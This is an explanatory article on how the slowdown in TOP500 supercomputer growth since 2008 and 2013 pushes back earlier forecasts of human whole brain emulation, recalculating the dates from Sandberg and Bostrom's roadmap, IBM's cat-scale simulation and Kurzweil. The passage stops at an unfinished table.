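# Slower supercomputer growth and the dates forecast for human brain emulation

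## What do supercomputer rankings have to do with brain emulation?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology in which a computer runs a model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has done this for a human being. Several forecasts from before 2010 put dates on it by extrapolating the speed of the world's fastest supercomputers, which had been growing tenfold every three to four years. That growth has since slowed. How the slowdown affects the dates depends on what an emulation would require of a computer and what the supercomputer rankings measure.

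### What an emulation demands of a computer

The standard account of brain emulation is Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a technical report from Oxford University. It describes scanning a brain's structure in detail, building a software model from the scan and running the model on suitable hardware. In the report's terms, a simulation has only some of the original system's properties, while an emulation has all the relevant ones and reproduces the internal chain of causes as well as the outward behavior. Which properties are relevant is an open question, and the answer determines the model's level of detail, which could range from simplified neurons that either fire or stay silent down to individual molecules.

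The proposal rests on the hypothesis that emulating a brain doesn't require understanding it as a whole. A database of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment would be enough. If so, the computer would hold the state of every part in memory, apply the rules to calculate the state a fraction of a millisecond later, and repeat. The work would be enormous but repetitive, and one could count the operations it requires.

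The memory required is the number of parts times the bytes needed to describe each. For a network of simplified spiking neurons, Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10^15 connections at eight bytes each, for a total of 8 × 10^15 bytes, or 8,000 terabytes.

The speed requirement is a rate, and the usual unit is FLOPS, floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a movable decimal point. A petaflops is 10^15 of them per second and an exaflops 10^18. For a model that advances in fixed time-steps, Sandberg and Bostrom give the work needed per second of brain activity as roughly

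(cost of one update × neurons ÷ time-step) + (cost of delivering one spike × firing rate × neurons × synapses per neuron).

For 10^11 neurons with 10,000 synapses each, firing once a second, and a time-step of a tenth of a millisecond, the first term is 10^11 ÷ 10^-4 = 10^15 updates per second, and the second is 1 × 10^11 × 10^4 = 10^15 spike deliveries per second. If an update takes ten operations and a delivery takes one, which are values chosen to keep the numbers round, the total is 1.1 × 10^16 FLOPS. More detailed models divide each neuron into electrically separate compartments, and with a thousand compartments per neuron the first term alone rises to 10^19 FLOPS. Most of the disagreement about how much computing a brain needs comes from modeling choices like these.

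These figures assume real-time emulation, in which one second of computing simulates one second of brain activity. A machine with a tenth of the required speed could run the same model but would take ten seconds to simulate each second. A shortage of memory is harder to work around, because a machine that can't hold the model in working memory must fetch the model's state from much slower storage at every step. Sandberg and Bostrom still judged speed the more serious obstacle, which is why forecasts of emulation came to rely on a ranking of computers by FLOPS.

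### Linpack and the TOP500

How many FLOPS a computer achieves depends on the problem it is solving, so a ranking must give every computer the same test. The TOP500, a list of the 500 fastest supercomputers with submitted results, uses Linpack, a benchmark introduced by the computer scientist Jack Dongarra. The computer must solve a dense system of n linear equations in n unknowns, meaning that practically every unknown appears in every equation. Under the rules in TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark*, the program must use a standard elimination method in 64-bit arithmetic, which takes about ⅔n³ operations. The score is that count divided by the running time. Ten million equations take about 6.7 × 10^20 operations, so a computer that solves them in five minutes scores about 2.2 exaflops.

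The TOP500 benchmark rules forbid shortcuts that reach the answer with fewer operations or at lower precision, so the list doesn't reflect better algorithms, a limitation its editors acknowledge. Extending a TOP500 curve into the future therefore projects only hardware progress. A way to update a simulated synapse with less computation would be an additional gain.

Linpack scores are also higher than the speeds most programs reach on the same machine. According to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), LineShine in Shenzhen, China, leads the latest list with a Linpack score of 2.198 exaflops, about 80% of its theoretical peak. On HPCG, a benchmark that depends more on how quickly data can move in and out of memory, it reaches 22 petaflops, or 1% of its Linpack score. A brain model has to read and rewrite a very large state at every step, so it would probably run well below the Linpack speed. Allowing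 lower precision, however, can raise the score. El Capitan, the American machine in second place, scores 1.809 exaflops on Linpack and 16.7 exaflops on a variant that permits lower-precision arithmetic for part of the work. An exaflops figure given without its benchmark is therefore ambiguous by a factor of ten or more.

The growth rate matters more than the level for forecasting dates, and Linpack is better supported as a measure of growth. Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015), in *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing*, compared the top machine of each year from 1993 to 2014 with the winner of the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for real scientific applications on supercomputers. The winning programs ran on average at half the Linpack speed of the top machine, but their speed grew by a factor of 1.85 a year, against 1.89 for the top machines. Prize-winning programs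 are exceptional, so half is a generous figure for ordinary code. But if the shortfall stays roughly constant, it shifts a forecast by a fixed number of years without changing the growth rate.

The TOP500 list grew out of yearly counts of installed machines that Hans Meuer, who ran a supercomputing conference in Germany, had published since 1986. By the end of that decade, the machines on sale differed so much in size that a count meant little. Meuer and Erich Strohmaier decided to rank a fixed number of systems by measured speed, and they, their collaborators and their successors have published the list every June and November since 1993. Manufacturers and computing centers submit the scores. The organizers check a random sample by contacting the sites directly, and they exclude any machine whose main purpose is a high ranking, according to the TOP500 rules for submission. TOP500's *Introduction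 and Objectives* warns that "errors are bound to exist". The list can cover only systems that its compilers know about, so it may omit a large computer whose owner submits no score.

Three curves drawn from the list recur in discussions of supercomputer growth.

| Curve | What it is | June 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top system | Linpack speed of the first machine | 2.198 exaflops | 2.198 exaflops |
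| Entry level | Linpack speed of the 500th machine | 2.66 petaflops | 2.857 petaflops |
| Total | Sum of all 500 | 18.73 exaflops | 19.57 exaflops |

The November values for the entry level and the total come from a Chinese news report, *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026). Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) gives the same score for the leader.

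The top system's speed is the most relevant curve for judging whether any machine on Earth could run a given emulation. It is also the most erratic, since it stays flat until somebody finishes a faster machine and then jumps. Between June and November 2026 it did not change, while the entry level rose by 7% and the total by a little over 4%. In the previous half-year the total had risen by 25%, from 14.99 to 18.73 exaflops, and LineShine's score equaled nearly three fifths of that increase. The entry level is much steadier because no single purchase can shift it far. This makes it a better guide to the pace of the whole field, though the machine it describes is almost 800 times slower than the leader. No emulation could use the total, because the 500 machines are in different buildings and work for different owners, but it is useful for measuring growth. The average speed is the total divided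 by 500, so it grows at the same rate.

### From a growth rate to a date

Sandberg and Bostrom express growth as a decade time, the number of years a quantity takes to grow tenfold ("decade" here means a factor of ten). A decade time of T years corresponds to a yearly growth factor of 10^(1/T) and a doubling time of 0.30T years. With T = 3.7, the yearly factor is 10^0.270 = 1.86, or growth of about 86% a year, and the quantity doubles in about 13 months. With T = 7, the factor is 10^0.143 = 1.39, or about 39% a year, and the quantity doubles in about 25 months.

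The unit is convenient because it turns forecasting into counting zeros:

years to wait = decade time × log₁₀(required speed ÷ present speed).

As a hypothetical example, if an emulation requires 10^20 FLOPS, the fastest existing machine reaches 10^15, and the decade time (the time it takes for top speed to grow tenfold) is 4 years, then computers need five tenfold increases, and the forecast is 20 years from now. The calculation uses only these three numbers, so it assumes that growth stays exponential at the same rate and that everything else an emulation needs will be ready by the time the computer is.

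The wait is the gap multiplied by the decade time, so an error in the decade time changes the wait more when the gap is larger. The table gives the wait in years for several gaps and three decade times.

| Gap to close | 4 years per tenfold step | 5 years | 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 1,000-fold | 12 | 15 | 21 |
| 100,000-fold | 20 | 25 | 35 |
| 10^10-fold | 40 | 50 | 70 |

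It is hard to tell from one edition of the list to the next whether supercomputers are becoming ten times faster every 4 years or every 5. Performance grows 33% in six months at the first rate and 26% at the second, a difference that one large new machine can hide. Confusing the two rates shifts the forecast by one year for a target ten times faster than today's machines, and by ten years for a target 10^10 times faster. If a tenfold increase actually takes 7 years, a forecast for the second target that assumes 4 is off by thirty years.

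A change in the pace of growth affects only the remaining steps. In the invented example, suppose the first two steps take 4 years each, and then growth slows so that the last three take 7 years each. The first two take 8 years in total and the last three take 21, so the machine arrives after 29 years instead of 20. The 9-year delay comes from 3 extra years for each of the last three steps.

If emulation needs ten times more computing than expected, the forecast date moves back by one decade time (the time supercomputers take to become ten times more powerful), however far away the date was. Sandberg and Bostrom used this to justify rough biological estimates, since an extra factor of ten would add only about five years. This justification weakens as growth slows. Uncertainty of a factor of 1,000 about what the brain requires, which is modest for this subject, spreads the forecast over 12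 years if the decade time is 4 years and over 21 years if it is 7.

### The fastest machine and the fixed budget

The date when a computer will be "fast enough" can mean either the date when the fastest machine in existence reaches the required speed, whatever it costs, or the date when a fixed sum, say $1 million, will buy that speed. The second date depends on price-performance, the computing speed bought per dollar.

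The two grow at different rates whenever the price of the leading machine changes. Its speed is price-performance multiplied by the money spent on it, so the yearly growth factors of those two quantities multiply. In decade times, the reciprocals add:

1 ÷ T(fastest machine) = 1 ÷ T(price-performance) + 1 ÷ T(spending).

Suppose speed per dollar grows tenfold every 5 years and the budget for the leading machine grows tenfold every 20 years, or about 12% a year. The fastest machine's speed then grows tenfold every 4 years, because 1/5 + 1/20 = 1/4. Someone who saw only the ranking might credit all of that growth to better technology. If budgets then stop growing, a tenfold increase in the fastest machine's speed takes 5 years, even though engineers are improving their chips as quickly as before.

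The forecast date also depends on the budget, because a larger budget buys the required computing power sooner. By Sandberg and Bostrom's figures, the fastest machine in June 2008 delivered 1 petaflops and cost about $100 million, or 10 million FLOPS per dollar. At that rate, $1 million bought 10^13 FLOPS, a hundredth of the fastest machine's speed. To close that gap, price-performance must improve tenfold twice, which takes ten years if each tenfold improvement takes five. Forecasts for the fastest machine and for a $1 million machine can therefore differ by a decade even if they rest on the same assumptions about the brain and technical progress. Sandberg and Bostrom dated their emulations for $1 million and gave a correction for a project spending $1 billion. The TOP500 publishes no prices, so a forecast for a fixed budget needs separate price data.

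## How did forecasts made before 2010 arrive at their dates?

Forecasts from before 2010 differ in the required speed, the starting speed, the decade time and the budget for the computer. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gives its inputs in the most detail, so anyone can redo its arithmetic.

### Counting operations at each level of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom sort possible models into eleven levels of detail. They adapted the list from one that John Fiala presented at a workshop in Oxford in 2007. Levels 1 to 3 represent brain functions, regions or averaged populations of neurons. Level 4, the spiking neural network, tracks when each neuron fires and how the state of each synapse changes. Level 5, electrophysiology, divides neurons into compartments and adds ion channels, currents and voltages. Level 6, the metabolome, adds the concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters in every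 compartment. Levels 7 to 9 add proteins, their states and their positions, level 10 simulates single molecules, and level 11 includes quantum mechanics.

Nobody knew which level would be enough. In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants chose levels 4 to 6. Two thought that less detail might be enough, and two suspected that an early emulation would need some elements from level 8 or 9. The roadmap therefore focuses on levels 4 to 6.

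For each level, the required speed is the number of things to update, times the operations per update, times the updates per second. At level 6, Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10^16 compartments with 100 metabolites each, or 10^18 quantities to update. With 1,000 operations per update and 10,000 updates per second, the required speed is 10^25 FLOPS.

The printed totals for levels 4 and 5 don't match their inputs. Level 4 has 10^15 connections, 10 operations and 1,000 time-steps per second, which makes 10^19 FLOPS, but the printed total is 10^18. Level 5 has 10^15 compartments, each needing 1,000 operations per millisecond, which makes 10^21 FLOPS. The printed total of 10^22 comes from multiplying by 10,000 time-steps instead of 1,000 milliseconds. On the roadmap's supercomputer trend, correcting the totals would move level 4's date 3.7 years later and level 5's 3.7 years earlier.

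Sandberg and Bostrom call their inputs order-of-magnitude estimates and "quite debatable". The earlier estimates they collected differ far more. Ralph Merkle, scaling up from the retina, put the brain's capacity at 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second. An estimate that treats microtubules, tiny structures inside cells, as computing elements comes to 10^28 FLOPS. If computing power grows tenfold every 3.7 years, going from 10^12 to 10^28 takes 59 years.

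### Three hardware trends

Sandberg and Bostrom fitted one growth curve to ordinary computers and two to supercomputers. In their formulas, t is the year.

| Quantity | Formula | Decade time |
|---|---|---|
| Commodity computers, MFLOPS per dollar | 2.33 × 10^(0.88(t − 2007)/5.6) | 6.4 years |
| TOP500 entry level, printed as FLOPS | 8.996 × 10^6 × 10^((t − 2008)/3.92) | 3.92 years |
| Supercomputers, MFLOPS per dollar | 10.26 × 10^((t − 2008)/3.7) | 3.7 years |

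An MFLOPS is a million FLOPS. The commodity curve starts from data on MIPS, millions of instructions of any kind per second. MIPS per dollar, adjusted for inflation, grew tenfold every 5.6 years. Floating-point speed grew roughly as MIPS to the power 0.88, so it took 5.6 ÷ 0.88, or 6.4 years, to grow tenfold per dollar. Sandberg and Bostrom also call a power of 0.8 "probably a safe assumption", which would lengthen that time to 7 years. The MIPS trend itself is more uncertain, since fits to different 20-year periods gave times for tenfold growth between 3.5 and 8.7 years. Over that range, the commodity date for level 5 could fall between 2045 and 2102.

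The entry-level formula has a misprinted unit. As printed, it gives the world's 500th-fastest supercomputer a speed of 9 million FLOPS in 2008, which would have cost a few dollars by the commodity formula. If the unit is MFLOPS, the speed is 9 teraflops (9 × 10^12 FLOPS), and the top system was 114 times faster. This agrees with Sandberg and Bostrom's remark that more powerful machines offered up to two orders of magnitude more.

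Sandberg and Bostrom's price curve for supercomputers assumes that speed per dollar grows tenfold every 3.7 years. They took that rate from Linpack speeds on the TOP500 between 1993 and 2008, not from prices, and based their starting point on a single machine, Roadrunner at Los Alamos National Laboratory (1.026 petaflops for about $100 million). If budgets for leading machines rose over those fifteen years, speed per dollar grew more slowly than speed, and the curve is too optimistic for anyone with a fixed budget.

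### Which budget do the dates assume?

The roadmap gives two dates for each level, one from the commodity curve and one from the supercomputer curve, both under the heading "$1 million". It also gives the date when $1 million would buy enough memory, assuming that memory per dollar grows tenfold every 4.8 years. The last column below is recalculated from the roadmap's price formula.

| Level | Required FLOPS | Memory, $1 million | Commodity, $1 million | Supercomputer, as printed | Supercomputer, recalculated for $1 million |
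|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking neural network | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 | 2019 | 2026 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10^22 | 2019 | 2068 | 2033 | 2041 |
| 6. Metabolome | 10^25 | 2029 | 2087 | 2044 | 2052 |
| 7. Proteome | 10^26 | 2034 | 2093 | 2048 | 2056 |
| 8. Protein complexes | 10^27 | 2038 | 2100 | 2052 | 2059 |
| 9. Their distribution | 10^30 | 2043 | 2119 | 2063 | 2070 |
| 10. Single molecules | 10^43 | 2069 | 2201 | 2111 | 2118 |

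The commodity column matches its heading. In 2007, $1 million bought 2.33 × 10^12 FLOPS on that curve, so a required speed F arrives in the year

2007 + 6.36 × log₁₀(F ÷ 2.33 × 10^12).

For level 5, the logarithm is 9.63 and the wait is 61.3 years, which gives 2068.3. The same formula, with its result rounded down to the year, gives every commodity date in the table.

The supercomputer dates follow from

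2008 + 3.7 × log₁₀(F ÷ 1.026 × 10^15).

For level 5, the logarithm is 6.99 and the wait is 25.9 years, which gives 2033.9, printed as 2033. The other rows match too. But 1.026 × 10^15 FLOPS was the speed of the whole Roadrunner machine, which cost $100 million. By the roadmap's price formula, $1 million bought only a hundredth of that speed, so the dates for $1 million should be 7.4 years later, the time that two tenfold increases take.

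The mistake also affects a note under the table. For a project that spends $1 billion, Sandberg and Bostrom subtract 11.1 years from the supercomputer dates, which is the time for three tenfold increases in computing power. That would be right if the budget had risen from $1 million. A rise from $100 million buys only ten times more computing power, so the correct subtraction is 3.7 years. The note therefore puts a billion-dollar level 5 machine in 2022, but the formula gives 2030.

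Sandberg and Bostrom say their price formula is uncertain by at least a factor of ten at any date. That is equivalent to 3.7 years, so the error is twice the smallest uncertainty they admit. Their main conclusion was that human brain emulation "should be possible before mid-century" if electrophysiological models are enough. This still holds on the supercomputer trend, which gives 2041, but not on the commodity trend, which gives 2068.

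The supercomputer column shows when a machine like the TOP500's leader would reach each speed, so a slowdown at the top of the list delays these dates directly. It also lengthens the gap between emulating a mouse brain and emulating a human one. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a mouse brain has 0.1% as many synapses as a human brain. If the computing required is proportional to the number of synapses, a mouse emulation needs a thousandth as much as a human one. It would then come 11 years earlier if supercomputers take 3.7 years to become ten times faster, and 21 years earlier if they take 7 years.

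### Scaling up from a running simulation

A forecaster can also take an existing simulation and scale up its computing requirements to the size of a human brain. Researchers at IBM and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory did this in November 2009, when they presented a simulation with more neurons and synapses than a cat's cerebral cortex. Their paper, *The Cat is Out of the Bag*, won a Gordon Bell Prize.

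The computer was Dawn, an IBM Blue Gene/P at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, with 147,456 processors. Modha (2009), an account by one of the paper's authors, gives its speed as 0.5 petaflops and its memory as 144 terabytes. The largest model had 1.62 billion neurons and 8.61 trillion synapses, which the team estimated was about 4.5% of the human cortex. Dawn took 83 seconds to simulate one second of the model's activity. A Livermore program director quoted by Berkeley Lab said the runs used all of the machine's nodes and memory.

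Scaling these numbers up in proportion gives

- memory: 144 terabytes ÷ 0.045 = 3,200 terabytes, or 3.2 petabytes
- speed: 0.5 petaflops × 83 ÷ 0.045 = 922 petaflops, or 0.92 exaflops.

The team published requirements of 4 petabytes and a little over 1 exaflops, so it had evidently added a small margin. The team's earlier work supports the memory figure well. Its models of part of a mouse cortex, a rat cortex and 1% of a human cortex all held between 50 and 62 billion synapses per terabyte, as did the cat-scale model, so memory use had grown in proportion to model size.

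The team plotted the three TOP500 curves from the early 1990s, extended them by ten years and concluded that "a near real-time human-scale simulation may become possible" in 2019. The roadmap gives the same year for level 4, but this agreement doesn't confirm the hardware trend, because both forecasts extend the same list. Their estimates of the required speed have separate origins, but agree less well than they seem to. IBM's exaflops estimate covers only the cortex, with about 1.9 × 10^14 synapses, while the roadmap assumes 10^15 connections for the whole brain. Dawn's run implies about 4,800 FLOPS per synapse in real time, or 4.8 × 10^18 FLOPS for 10^15 synapses. The roadmap's supercomputer formula reaches that speed in 2021.

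CRN's *IBM Simulates A Cat's Brain* (2009) described the cat-scale run as the first "near real-time cortical simulation", although it ran 83 times slower than real time.

The model also did not emulate any animal, because its neurons had a single compartment each and their connections followed statistics from mammalian cortex, not the wiring of a particular brain. Modha said that the cat-scale simulation did not behave like a cat, and that neuroscientists did not know how to wire up a system that thinks. The 2019 date was for a model with as many neurons and synapses as a human cortex. According to Future Timeline (2026), researchers were still proposing to build such a model in 2026, on Europe's exascale machine JUPITER.

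The same method can check the level 5 figure against a run that Sandberg and Bostrom describe. In 2006, Mikael Djurfeldt and colleagues simulated 22 million neurons with six compartments each and 11 billion synapses, on hardware with a nominal speed of 11.5 teraflops. Simulating one second of activity took 5,942 seconds. Running in real time would have required 11.5 × 10^12 × 5,942 ÷ (1.1 × 10^10), or 6.2 million FLOPS per synapse. For 10^15 synapses the total is 6.2 × 10^21, close to the printed 10^22. The agreement is partly luck, because the roadmap assumes 10,000 compartments per neuron rather than six. Still, it suggests that the printed level 5 figure was realistic for the software of the time.

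Henry Markram's Blue Brain Project in Switzerland modeled a much smaller piece of tissue at a similar level of detail. Its model of a cortical column, a small block of cortex, had 10,000 neurons with realistic shapes and 10^8 synapses, and ran on a Blue Gene supercomputer with a peak speed of 22.4 teraflops. In July 2009, Markram told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that a detailed model of the human brain could be built within ten years. The Human Brain Project, the European program he later led, planned to run its human-scale model on an exascale machine.

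One exaflops may be too little for a human-scale model, judging by Blue Brain's hardware. The project had 2.24 gigaflops (2.24 × 10^9 FLOPS) of peak speed per neuron. The same speed per neuron for 10^11 neurons comes to 2.2 × 10^20 FLOPS, or 220 exaflops, which the roadmap's supercomputer trend reaches in 2027. Sandberg and Bostrom found no documented speed for the column simulation, so running in real time could require more or less than this. On a one-exaflops machine, a human-scale model would have needed simpler neurons or more efficient software, or would have had to run slower than real time.

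### Forecasts based on cheap computers

Ray Kurzweil's forecasts, the best known of the period, rest on a different trend. His book *The Singularity Is Near* asks when $1,000 will buy enough computing to match a brain. The formula is in its appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). With S for the calculations per second that $1,000 buys, Kurzweil fits twentieth-century machines with

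log₁₀ S = 6.00 × (20.40 ÷ 6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00.

In this formula, the exponent of ten grows exponentially, so the time it gives for a tenfold increase falls from 3.8 years in 2005 to 3.0 years in 2023.

Kurzweil used two requirements. The lower one, 10^16 calculations per second, is for "functional simulation", a program that does what each brain region does without copying its neurons. It rounds up from estimates of 10^14 to 10^15 that scale up from known regions such as the retina. The higher one is for a model with the important behavior of every neuron and connection:

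10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections × 10^2 transactions per second × 10^3 calculations = 10^19 calculations per second.

Only the higher figure corresponds to whole brain emulation, and Kurzweil used it for copying a particular person's mind.

The formula gives 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000 in late 2022, and the appendix gives the date as "around the year 2023". Elsewhere Kurzweil moved the date forward to about 2020 by relying on special-purpose chips and the idle time of computers on the internet. The formula reaches 10^19 in 2031, in line with Kurzweil's view that the hardware for copying a mind would cost $1,000 in the early 2030s. This is inconsistent with another of the book's arguments, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs. In that argument, $1,000 buys about 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s, a hundredth of the formula's figure.

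The assumption that growth accelerates matters more for the harder target. If price-performance had kept growing at the formula's 2005 rate, $1,000 would have bought 10^16 calculations per second in 2025 and 10^19 in 2036, two and five years later than with acceleration. The assumption also made Kurzweil relaxed about errors in the biology, since he thought that underestimating the brain's computing power by a factor of a billion would delay the date by only about 21 years. At the roadmap's steady 3.7 years per factor of ten, the delay would be 33 years.

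Kurzweil also expected supercomputers to reach 10^16 calculations per second early in the 2010s, but the dates forecast for $1,000 computers don't depend on that.

| Forecast | Required speed per second | Computer | Trend extended | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, levels 4, 5 and 6 | 10^18, 10^22, 10^25 | About $100 million, printed as $1 million | TOP500 speed | 2019, 2033, 2044 |
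| Sandberg and Bostrom, levels 4, 5 and 6 | 10^18, 10^22, 10^25 | $1 million | Commodity price-performance | 2042, 2068, 2087 |
| Modha and colleagues, human cortex | 10^18 | Leading supercomputer | TOP500 speed | 2019 |
| Kurzweil, functional simulation | 10^16 | $1,000 | Price-performance, accelerating | About 2020 to 2023 |
| Kurzweil, copying a mind | 10^19 | $1,000 | Price-performance, accelerating | Early 2030s |

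Slower growth on the TOP500 undermines the forecasts in the first and third rows. It affects the others only if cheap computers also slowed down. That is likely if the slowdown had a shared cause, such as chip technology, but not if it came from something like flat supercomputer budgets.

### Heat, cooling and communication

The forecasters who relied on the TOP500 knew that supercomputer growth might not last. Sandberg and Bostrom attributed supercomputers' lead over ordinary machines to parallelism, since the number of processors in each supercomputer was growing exponentially. They warned that this growth could soon run into limits on energy, cooling and space, and that better chips might not lead directly to better supercomputers.

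The roadmap cited a 2004 study by Erik DeBenedictis, who expected heat to become the main obstacle for massively parallel machines in ten to twenty years. He estimated that the performance attainable at that stage, after 2016, would be between 10^18 and 10^21 FLOPS. The roadmap's requirement for level 4 falls at the bottom of that range, but level 5, as printed, needs ten times the top of the range and level 6 needs 10,000 times the top. The supercomputer formula reaches 10^21 FLOPS in 2030, so every later date in that column assumes that something has replaced the technology of the time.

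Sandberg and Bostrom thought this was a fair assumption. Computing had already moved from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits without slowing, and they listed possible successors, including superconducting and optical logic. They thought growth was more likely to end for economic reasons, such as weaker demand, costlier factories or longer development times. They also saw room for gains outside the trend. A study of climate modeling had found that custom-designed chips could cut costs by a factor of 24 to 34, equal to five or six years of growth at the supercomputer rate.

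Brains suit parallel computers because neurons all act at once and most parts interact only with their neighbors. But spikes have to travel between processors, and that traffic can become the bottleneck. In the 2006 simulation by Djurfeldt and colleagues, speed rose in proportion to the number of processors up to 4,096, but at 8,192 there was an overhead of 23%. Memory is another difficulty, because the amount a dollar buys was growing tenfold every 4.8 years, while access times were taking 18.9 years to improve tenfold. A processor would therefore need longer and longer to update everything in its memory. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed using more processors, each with its own memory, which means still more parallelism.

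Extrapolating from the technology trends of the time, IBM expected the real-time human-scale simulation it projected for 2019 to need a dedicated nuclear power plant. Dawn drew 1.4 megawatts, according to ISPR's *IBM Unveils a new brain simulator* (2010). An exaflops machine, 2,000 times faster, would draw 2.8 gigawatts at the same efficiency. IBM was therefore forecasting what the speed trend would make possible, without promising that anyone would pay to run it.

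The 2019 date was still being forecast in 2012. That year Hans Meuer, the TOP500's co-founder, told a meeting at the House of Lords that exascale computers would arrive by 2019 and would be powerful enough to simulate the human brain, according to Computer Weekly's *Supercomputers will reach 'exascale' speeds within decade*. A year later, the neuroscientist Markus Diesmann was less definite. Gizmodo quoted him as saying that simulation at the level of individual nerve cells and synapses would be possible with exascale computers "hopefully available within the next decade".

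## When did supercomputer growth slow, and by how much?

The three TOP500 curves slowed at different times. The entry level fell below its old trend in June 2008, the total in June 2013, and the top system only after that. Since then, the total and the top system have taken about seven years to grow tenfold, roughly twice as long as before, and the entry level has slowed much more.

### Growth rates between five lists

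*Highlights of the 51st TOP500 List* (Strohmaier, 2018) gives the values for the first list, in June 1993. Most later values come from the summaries that TOP500 publishes with each list, and 翁 reports the latest entry level and total.

| List | Top system | Entry level | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | 59.7 gigaflops | 0.422 gigaflops | 1.17 teraflops |
| June 2008 | 1.026 petaflops | 9.0 teraflops | 11.7 petaflops |
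| June 2013 | 33.86 petaflops | 96.6 teraflops | 223 petaflops |
| June 2018 | 122.3 petaflops | 716 teraflops | 1.22 exaflops |
| November 2026 | 2.198 exaflops | 2.857 petaflops | 19.57 exaflops |

The entry level rose by a factor of 21,300 from June 1993 to June 2008. Since log₁₀ 21,300 = 4.33, its decade time was 15 ÷ 4.33 = 3.5 years, or growth of 94% a year. The same calculation gives the following decade times for each curve and period, with yearly growth in brackets.

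| Period | Top system | Entry level | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 to June 2008 | 3.5 years (92%) | 3.5 years (94%) | 3.8 years (85%) |
| June 2008 to June 2013 | 3.3 years (101%) | 4.9 years (61%) | 3.9 years (80%) |
| June 2013 to June 2018 | 9.0 years (29%) | 5.7 years (49%) | 6.8 years (40%) |
| June 2018 to November 2026 | 6.7 years (41%) | 14.0 years (18%) | 7.0 years (39%) |

The three curves rose almost in parallel for fifteen years, until 2008. Over the next five years, only the entry level fell behind, and the top system grew slightly faster than before. All three grew more slowly after June 2013.

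### The entry level after 2008

TOP500's editors date the first slowdown in supercomputer growth to June 2008. TOP500's *Chinas Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Retains Top Spot* (2014) reports that the speed of the slowest computer on the list grew 90% a year between 1994 and 2008 and 55% a year afterwards. Strohmaier and colleagues fitted exponential curves to the data in 2015 and found nearly the same rates. Speed grew by a factor of 1.91 a year before the slowdown and 1.55 after it, so the time needed for a tenfold increase rose from 3.6 to 5.3 years. Over eleven years, the earlier rate multiplies speed by about 1,230 and the later rate by 124, which Strohmaier and colleagues round to 1,000 and 100.

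Measuring from June 2008 makes later growth look slower, because the entry level had just jumped from 5.9 to 9.0 teraflops in six months. TOP500 linked the jump to quad-core processors, which 283 of the 500 machines used and which run Linpack very well. But the slowdown is real, because growth from November 2007, one list earlier, to June 2013 was still only 65% a year, compared with 94% before.

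This slowdown did not show in the total for five years because the largest machines were getting faster so quickly. Based on the published scores, the ten fastest machines supplied 27% of the list's total speed in June 2008 and 48% in June 2013. Their combined speed doubled every year, while the combined speed of the other 490 grew by 68% a year. The 2014 announcement suggested that the market for the very largest systems might be behaving differently from the rest.

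In *TOP500 and Accidental Benchmarking*, Strohmaier (2021) connects the two trends through purchasing habits. A computing center with a steady budget that replaces its machine every four years instead of every two can spend twice as much on each replacement. Its new machines are then larger than the old trend would suggest, which keeps the total higher, but only as long as the intervals between purchases keep getting longer.

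### The total after 2013

The combined performance of the supercomputers on the TOP500 list grew more slowly after June 2013. It rose from 123 to 223 petaflops in the year to June 2013, but by only 23%, to 274 petaflops, in the following year. The Register's *Top500* (2013) had expected the total to reach an exaflops in about two years. At the 2012–13 growth rate it would have taken two and a half years, but it took five, until June 2018. TOP500 noted at the time that the increase was still well below the trend that had held until 2013.

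Strohmaier told Data Center Knowledge that growth "collapsed very rapidly" in 2013, from about 80% a year to about 40%, and has been exponential at the lower rate since. Both rates match the growth table above. At 40% a year, a thousandfold increase takes about 21 years, compared with 11 or 12 at the old rate.

Rates calculated from two lists could be misleading if either list was unusual. Fitting a line to many lists is a better test, and it can also show whether growth has been exponential, because exponential growth at a constant rate is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A line fitted on that scale to the totals from eleven lists between June 2013 and November 2026 gives a decade time of 6.8 years, compared with 6.9 from the first and last lists alone. All eleven totals lie within 12% of the line, although the total grew 88-fold over the period. The new trend has therefore been very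 regular for more than thirteen years.

### The fastest machine

The top system's growth is harder to measure because record machines are large, rare purchases, so performance rises in jumps. Strohmaier and colleagues list the leader each November from 1993 to 2014. The leading score did not rise in four of the first twenty years of that series, and in 2002 it rose fivefold when Japan's Earth Simulator took first place.

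Despite the jumps, the long-run trend up to 2013 is clear. A line fitted to the performance of the fastest supercomputer each November from 1993 to 2008 shows a tenfold increase every 3.6 years, close to the 3.5 years calculated from the endpoints. Extending the fit to 2013 also gives 3.6 years.

Extending the 1993–2008 line gives the speed that the old trend would have produced:

| List | Old trend | Actual leader |
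|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | 25 petaflops | Tianhe-2, 33.86 petaflops |
| November 2014 | 47 petaflops | Tianhe-2, 33.86 petaflops |
| June 2018 | 457 petaflops | Summit, 122.3 petaflops |
| November 2026 | 98 exaflops | LineShine, 2.198 exaflops |

When Tianhe-2, built by China's National University of Defense Technology, appeared in June 2013, it was about 80% faster than the trend predicted. It was still a third faster that November, so judged by the fastest machine, the 2008 forecasts were on schedule in 2013. In November 2014 it still ranked first with the same score, but it had fallen below the trend. The fastest supercomputer is now more than 40 times slower than the old trend predicts.

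How fast the top system has grown since then depends on where the measurement starts. Tianhe-2 nearly doubled the record set six months earlier by the American machine Titan. Measuring from Tianhe-2's debut understates growth because it starts at a peak and includes the long wait for a successor. Measuring from 2008 overstates growth because it includes five years of the old, faster trend. The next table shows the decade time up to November 2026 for several starting points.

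| Starting point | Speed at the start | Decade time to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
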